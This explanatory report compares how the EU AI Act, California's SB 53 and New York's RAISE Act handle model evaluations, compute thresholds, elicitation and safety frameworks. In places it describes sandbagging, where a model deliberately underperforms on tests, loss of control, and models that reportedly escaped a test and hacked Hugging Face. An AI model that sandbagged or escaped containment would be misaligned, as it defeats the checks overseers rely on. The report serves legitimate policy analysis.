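# Evaluation duties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

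## The three laws, whom they cover and what a model evaluation is

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. All three cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and rely in some way on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The EU AI Act requires developers to run such tests to a legal standard and lets the European Commission run its own. The two state laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a document on how they manage severe risks, but neither prescribes a particular test. The AI Act calls the company that trains a model a "provider" and the state laws call it a "developer", but the difference in wording matters little.

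### What a model evaluation is

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to know whether it could help criminals break into computer networks. Its testers build fifty practice networks, each with a planted weakness and a secret string of characters behind it. The model gets a command line and one hour per network, and a program checks whether it found the string, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. The model finds 14 of the 50 strings, a score of 28%. Before the test, the company had written down that it would hold the model back at a threshold of 50% or above until it had built safeguards against misuse. Because the score is below the threshold, the company releases the model.

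The 28% score depends on how the testers used the model as well as on the model itself. If the model cracks a particular network one time in ten, a single attempt will most likely record a failure. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a real attacker is free to try ten times. Better tools, better prompts and some further training on hacking problems would raise the score again. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. With enough of it, the same model might pass 50%, and the company's own rule would then have kept it off the market. A score shows the least a model can do, but says little about the most it can do unless the testers tried about as hard as the eventual misuser will.

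Refusals make this worse, because developers train their models to decline requests for help with crime, and a low score may show only that the model declined. To measure ability, testers need a version that does not refuse or a way to get past the refusals, and outsiders do not always get either. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on Anthropic's release of the model of that name, inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested the model with only the shallowest access, while Anthropic kept its methods for obtaining non-refusing answers in-house. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The commentary worried that users, with far more time and with elicitation methods not yet invented, would find abilities that such testers had missed.

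Besides hacking, evaluations test whether a model gives expert help with biological weapons or deceives the people supervising it. In adversarial testing, evaluators try to make the model misbehave. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how well they do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities in this area are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Developers and governments already face decisions about how to release capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and that the White House responded by briefly exploring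 government review of such models before release.

### How each law came about

The EU had drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 legislators hurried to add rules for general-purpose models. They adopted the Act in 2024. Its duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the duties in more detail. Developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

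California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have put obligations on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors. It also contained a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out the following June and set out an approach that became known as "trust but verify". Wiener adopted the phrase within weeks. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that another of his bills, SB 53, would now include transparency duties for the largest AI companies.

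CSIS reports that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final text. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

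New York's law has gone through more versions, and descriptions of it often mix them up. The bill as first introduced required outside audits. The amended text that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

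Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of agreed changes, which New York calls chapter amendments, and the legislature enacted them in March 2026. The amendments replaced most of the June text with language close to California's and removed the release ban. The rewritten act takes effect in January 2027, and DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee it.

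California may soon change SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which are still only proposals, call for state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry them out (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work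 on short timelines*, 2026).

### Which models and companies fall under each law

All three laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 25,000 chips about 116 days. The same 25,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in under twelve days.

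Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities". This puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, whose developers have the heaviest duties, including evaluation. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as benchmark results, model size and number of users. It can change the threshold itself without asking the legislature for a new act.

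Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish a shorter transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds the two states' definitions identical except for a few qualifiers in New York's law, which exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

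Neither state has a power like the Commission's to designate models. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be exceptionally good at designing pathogens, no official in either state could decide to bring it under these laws. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

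Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales yet could train a model well above 10²⁶ operations without needing a safety framework. The model would be just as dangerous as if a company with high revenue had it. Under the AI Act, revenue does not affect whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk.

The laws also cover different risks. The two state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human involvement, or from the model escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's concept of systemic risk also includes large-scale manipulation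 and violations of rights. CSIS judges the EU rules broader than any state law enacted so far, both in the models they cover and in the risks and harms they address.

Developers seldom stop at one training run, and SB 53 counts the operations used in the original run plus those used in later modifications, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, which makes it a frontier model. The RAISE Act counts operations the same way. The AI Act's preamble also counts all computation meant to enhance the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic training data.

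When a different company modifies a model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that company as a developer in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ to acquire the duties. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a set amount of compute.

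It is harder to tell how the laws treat distillation, in which a developer trains a large model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller one. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the operations. New York's June 2025 text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The rewrite dropped that provision, along with the requirement that other frontier models have compute costs above $100 million. Under the wording that remains in New York and California, the operations used to train the larger model do not seem to count towards the smaller model's total.

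### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. The Hugging Face intrusion came from models that OpenAI was still testing, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so in-house use does not trigger a transparency report. A large developer must, however, describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Every three months, it must also send a summary of any assessment of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. New York's rewritten act follows the same scheme, except that the summaries go to the Department of Financial Services.

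The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have gone much further. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating frontier models and for complying with the law. A company that used an unreleased model to write its everyday software would have deployed it, and the release ban would have applied to this internal use.

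The AI Act is the least clear of the three laws about models that never reach the market. Its duties attach to models that a developer places on the EU market. The preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties. How this addition applies to a model that never reaches the market is open to argument. The developer would surely rely on the wording about the market, and the Commission on the word "always".

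### Where the compute line fails

Compute is a practical legal test because a company can estimate it before anyone evaluates the model. Companies plan training runs in advance and know roughly how large they will be, so a regulator with no testers can still determine whom the law covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute on these grounds, but only as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and then closer scrutiny through evaluations. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changes.

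A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow as AI develops. It becomes too broad because more companies cross it as chips improve and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that a regime based on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that used a 10²⁵ threshold, arguing that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

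Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so capable models fall below the compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its threshold, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to ability. Since then, developers have relied heavily on distillation, synthetic data and later training in reasoning, which regulatory counts of compute often leave out.

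On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is the clearest evidence on this side, and it comes from the developer itself, as Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The state laws count the later stages of training toward their thresholds, and Kaplan's figure already includes those stages, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes Kaplan's remark that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

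Under SB 53, then, most of the Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models. Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports for them or cover them in the parts of its safety framework that the statute requires. The company is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the 10²⁶ threshold is enough and its revenue is far above $500 million. "Most" allows for such a model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, are above the threshold and that several of the Opus models are below it. The same will be true under New York's act when it takes effect. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under either act, however capable the models were.

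The AI Act is more likely to cover Claude models, because its presumption applies above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. Kaplan's "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could still be well above 10²⁵. His statement does not rule out that some models fall below 10²⁵, but the Commission could still designate those. Some invented cases show how much the laws now differ.

| Model and developer | EU AI Act | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
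|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on sale, revenue of $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model; safety framework and transparency report due |
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, on sale, revenue of $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on sale, no revenue | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model; transparency report but no safety framework |
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations, distilled from a larger model, on sale | Only if the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |
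| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in-house use only, revenue of $2 billion | Open to argument | Safety framework must cover it; risk summaries go to the state |

The margin above the EU's threshold will shrink too. Nesov guesses that one of the Fable models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If so, a developer could now match that model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is the states' threshold. Another improvement of that size would cut the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵, well below the states' threshold and not very far above the EU's.

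A legal threshold could instead use pre-training loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for common limits among the laboratories, and Kaplan's article, published a month later, is mainly about it. Loss is more closely related to ability than a count of operations is. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a threshold based on loss alone would miss whatever that stage adds. Kaplan himself sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

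Outsiders who want to check a compute figure usually work from the rule of thumb that pre-training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Nesov first assumed that the Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters at a time and read 120 tokens for each of them, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he revised his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Both sets of numbers were plausible to a well-informed observer, but they put the same models on opposite sides of the legal threshold. Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high.

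Estimating the number of operations from the hardware is no more reliable. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second, or more, when they use a less precise number format, and SB 53 counts operations equally regardless of format. Someone who knew exactly how many chips a company had run and for how long, but not which format they used, could still be wrong by a factor of two.

Outsiders must therefore rely on what the developer says about its compute. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission, which can ask for more information. New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts, but Gluck's list of its contents includes no compute figure. California requires no such filing. Its Department of Technology is responsible for reviewing the law's definitions every year, and the department's *Transparency in Frontier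 AI Act* says one aim of the review is coverage that parties other than the developer can verify. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's.

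## The EU duty to evaluate at the state of the art

The EU AI Act requires only developers of models with systemic risk to run model evaluations. Under Article 55(1)(a), they must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must therefore use established methods that are among the best available, rather than any test they choose.

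Point (b) requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. Point (c) requires developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it.

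Article 55 sets a standard for the quality of the test but does not specify what score is too high. Point (b) leaves it to the developer to judge what the result means and act on it.

### A duty that rises with the methods

Legislators deliberately left the technical detail out of the Act. Very specific rules would have been obsolete before they applied, and very vague ones would have left companies unsure how to comply, as the think tank interface explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Legislators used the phrase "state of the art" to avoid both problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, they expected technical experts to supply the methods and revise them as the field advanced. Such a phrase is a dynamic reference, meaning that what the law requires can change while its text stays the same.

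In the example of the practice networks, the model scored 28% against a threshold of 50%. Suppose that a year later researchers publish a tool with which the same model scores 54%. Once that tool is part of the state of the art, a developer that tests its next model without it falls short of Article 55, even though the text of the law has not changed. Models already on sale can also be affected, because the Code of Practice lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one of the grounds for a developer to reopen its assessment of an existing model. The 28% result may therefore soon be revised.

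The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors run the same one.

Read literally, the two definitions imply that a method stops being state of the art once every developer adopts it, because it then becomes best practice, even if nobody has found anything better. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, and the Code's instruction to interpret it by its purpose would allow the Commission to ignore the problem. A sensible exception lets developers use a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a model that cannot write working code needs no elaborate hacking test.

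### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55 gives developers three ways to show that they meet these duties: a harmonised standard, a code of practice, or another adequate means that the Commission assesses. These options differ considerably in legal strength.

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove a breach instead of the developer having to prove compliance. No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models exists yet. In May 2026 the Commission's *General FAQ* listed ten areas in which it had requested standards, and said the work in progress concerned high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024) also tells the Commission to request standards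 for the general-purpose duties, but only "as applicable".

The Code of Practice was meant to fill the gap until a standard is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that show compliance in another way. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that it did, but Article 55 attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards, and the Commission calls it "unique" to them in its FAQ. The Commission can still find that a signatory has breached the Act.

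The Commission announced the first 26 signatories at the start of August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Its list in September 2026 had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it probably has no practical effect on many of the smaller firms on the list.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and the September 2026 list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

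A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and it has no official template for doing so. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour the Commission will look for even from companies that have not signed. Officials can check the conduct of a signatory such as OpenAI against a list of written commitments, but they would need more expertise to assess Meta, which did not sign, because they would have to judge its methods on their merits.

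The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

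### From a list of risks to the Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text online, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, which helps explain why it demands so much.

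A signatory starts with a safety framework, which sets out its risk thresholds and how it will respond when a model reaches them. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework must also specify when the company will run lighter tests during and after training, and estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. The chapter leaves the timing of the lighter tests open, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, suggests running them at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before new teams inside the company get access.

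Before release comes the full assessment. The developer first draws up a list of risks, and four of them are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

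The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

For each risk on its list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. One might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The scenarios shape the later steps because the developer has to model the path from the model's abilities to the harm and design its evaluations accordingly. The chapter requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, and specifies little else about them.

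The developer then runs its evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody had predicted. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a single word such as "moderate" also satisfies the chapter. This is a weak point because two companies could give identical test results different labels without breaking a rule on estimation.

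Next, the developer compares the results with its risk tiers, which it has defined in advance in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any level the model has reached. In an example from METR's draft, a model reaches a hacking tier when, with full elicitation, it solves half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR adds that the Code does not prescribe this or any other tier.

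The developer must leave a safety margin below the tier to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the company with the 50% threshold thinks better tools might add ten points, it should treat 40% as its limit. A model that scores 28% would pass and one that scores 43% would not. The chapter does not specify the size of the margin, so another company could defend a margin of two points.

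Under the chapter, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if this comparison leads it to find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a release ban, but the developer decides what counts as acceptable. A signatory can also relax its criteria by revising its safety framework at any time, as long as it records and explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says that fixing the criteria in advance keeps companies from relaxing them just before a release.

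The last step is to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

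The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. These let an official see, for instance, whether the model failed at a task or refused to try. If a software fault had spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and 29 samples would be needed to raise the chance above 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but someone there has to suspect a problem first.

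The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. Because outsiders cannot read the full reports, almost no one except the AI Office can check them.

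### How good the evaluations must be

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standards for evaluations in the full assessment. The lighter tests during development do not have to meet them.

A rigorous evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test as run. The glossary's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. The evaluation also needs external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the evaluation. A developer can show that they can if outsiders repeat it successfully, or by giving the AI Office the code, data and elicitation methods.

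**Elicitation.** Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to keep the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities low. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. The appendix mentions more computing time, better tools, better prompts and further training. The testers' effort must at least match what the misuser in the risk scenario could manage, and their set-up must match how people will use the model. The European Commission cites the set-up requirement for models that work as AI agents, which use tools to act on their own, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

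A developer has less effort to match if its scenarios involve a lone amateur than if they involve a skilled gang. For theft of the model, the chapter describes an outside attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for the person who misuses a model. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation limits how far a developer can reduce the required effort by choosing a convenient scenario, but only if someone can say what the state of the art is.

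A developer that relies on safeguards to call a risk acceptable must test those safeguards too, including against people who try to get round them. Suppose a model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the company justifies its release solely by a filter that blocks such answers. The testers must then attack the filter and consider whether it will still work as attackers learn.

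**People.** The team must combine skill in testing with knowledge of the risk. A PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work counts as an indication of this. A strong programmer with no knowledge of virology would therefore not be adequate as the only member of a biological-weapons team.

**Access, resources and time.** Where appropriate, testers must get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and technical data from inside it. They need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find faults or refusals that lower scores. The appendix considers at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods. That minimum is shorter than the several months available to the thieves described in the same chapter. Testers can make up some of the difference because they have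 a version that does not refuse, which misusers usually lack.

**External evaluators.** A signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with the same quality of access, information and time. In 2026 the AI Office held a consultation on who should qualify, announced in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The chapter exempts a signatory from this requirement in two cases.

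One is that the developer looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must see no materially different way for it to cause harm.

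The rule for reference models is fairly loose. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as one without having been assessed under the Code, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A model exempted from external evaluation under this rule can itself become a reference model once the developer has completed the rest of the process for it. A developer could therefore in principle release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, without external evaluation of any of them. The rule limits this by requiring that no step materially increase the risk, but the developer decides whether a step meets that requirement.

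### What eight companies reported

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' published test reports, for one model each, with the Code's clause on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods like those the clause lists. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "Not Mentioned".

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
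|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts or computing time | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking (up to 12 attempts) and AI self-improvement tests | Hacking (10 to 50 attempts) and deception tests (50 attempts) |
| Tools such as a code editor | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Scaffolding (software that guides the model through a long task) | Hacking tests | Used, tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
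| Improved prompts | Weapons tests | Used, tests not specified | Weapons and hacking tests |
| Version that does not refuse | Weapons tests | Used, tests not specified | None listed |

Even the three companies that reported their methods published results that are hard to compare. A hacking score measured over 12 attempts is not directly comparable to one measured over 50. OpenAI did not say which evaluations used the version of its model without refusals, so readers could not tell which low scores might reflect refusals. The chapter would require companies to include that information in a Model Report, but the report would go to the AI Office rather than the public.

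The comparison covers only what companies published, and a company may have done more than it disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 all came out before the duty applied in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Of the five companies that published nothing about elicitation, only xAI had signed the chapter. The table is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke the Code, but better evidence that elicitation was not yet a shared practice in 2025, since those five are more than half of the companies compared.

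An earlier study, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, looks more favourable. It compared company documents with a draft of the chapter and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. However, it looked for precedents across whole policies, and a promise to test thoroughly is much easier to find than an account of how testers did so for a given model.

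### Who decides what the state of the art is

The Act and the Code leave open how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims and when to raise expectations, according to *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a developer tests its model with ten attempts per task and good tools, and calls this the state of the art. A university group then publishes a method of further training that doubles the score of a similar model. The developer replies that nobody has repeated the result, that the method is expensive, and that it might not work on its own model. Neither the Act nor the Code settles whether the state of the art now includes the new method.

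Eder and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot settle what counts as the state of the art. If it goes beyond what developers accept among themselves, it needs some other validation, such as peer review, independent replication or structured expert judgment. They propose three criteria: a measure must be technically feasible, it must strike a good balance between effectiveness and burden, and outsiders must be able to verify the claims made for it.

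Each criterion would leave room for dispute in the example. The developer could say that doubling the cost of testing for one risk is disproportionate, and the university group could answer that the risk of a pandemic justifies it. Secret methods are a harder problem, because if one company has an unpublished method that draws out far more of a model's ability, its rivals cannot reasonably be in breach for not using it. But the company then has a reason to keep the method secret, which keeps the standard low for everyone else. The summary of the memo by The Future Society (2026), the think tank that co-wrote it, suggests partial disclosure where full publication would be a security risk.

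The memo also proposes that experts and officials look for gaps in current practice and that anyone be able to submit evidence for a better method. The AI Office would assess the submissions, with help from the Act's panel of independent scientists where needed, and record the accepted methods in a register. This would spread the work of inventing methods, and developers would not have to guess which methods are accepted. It would not reduce the AI Office's work much, because the Office would still need people who understand competing evaluation methods well enough to decide which is better.

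The word "standardised" in Article 55 adds a further difficulty, because a protocol becomes standard when many organisations have agreed on it, and by then the forefront of research has usually moved. The usual European standards process can take years, according to interface. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) found considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when and by whom. The Code largely avoids the problem by requiring rigorous, reproducible, state-of-the-art evaluations without naming a particular test that every developer must run.

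Governments have begun to agree on some basic evaluation practices. In July 2026 an international network of public AI testing bodies published guidance on automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers choosing a test, designing the protocol, experimenting with elicitation, and running and debugging the code. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends the guidance to outside evaluators and to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. But the guidance does not cover two of the methods listed in the Code, namely studies of how much a model helps a human novice and attacks by skilled human testers. These may be more informative for questions such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

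The Code is no more specific about thresholds. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that it requires measurable risk tiers without enough practical guidance on implementing them. Official guidance has so far been piecemeal. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed interpretation of one commitment, but it covers who inside a company is responsible for risk, not evaluations. The experts who drafted the chapter had asked for regular updates, for instance every two years, and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between.

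For now, each developer is the first to judge whether its own methods are the state of the art. When signatories rely on a method as the state of the art, the chapter requires them to record why they consider it so and to give that record to the AI Office on request.

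## The California and New York duty to publish a safety framework and keep to it

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law sets no standard for model evaluations, so it avoids the argument over the state of the art. The developer chooses the framework's content and needs nobody's approval for it, but once the framework is public, the state's Attorney General can sue the developer for breaking it. New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same duty from January 2027.

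### What goes into a framework

The statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics. The developer must describe how it approaches each of them:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
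- reviewing the results and the safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
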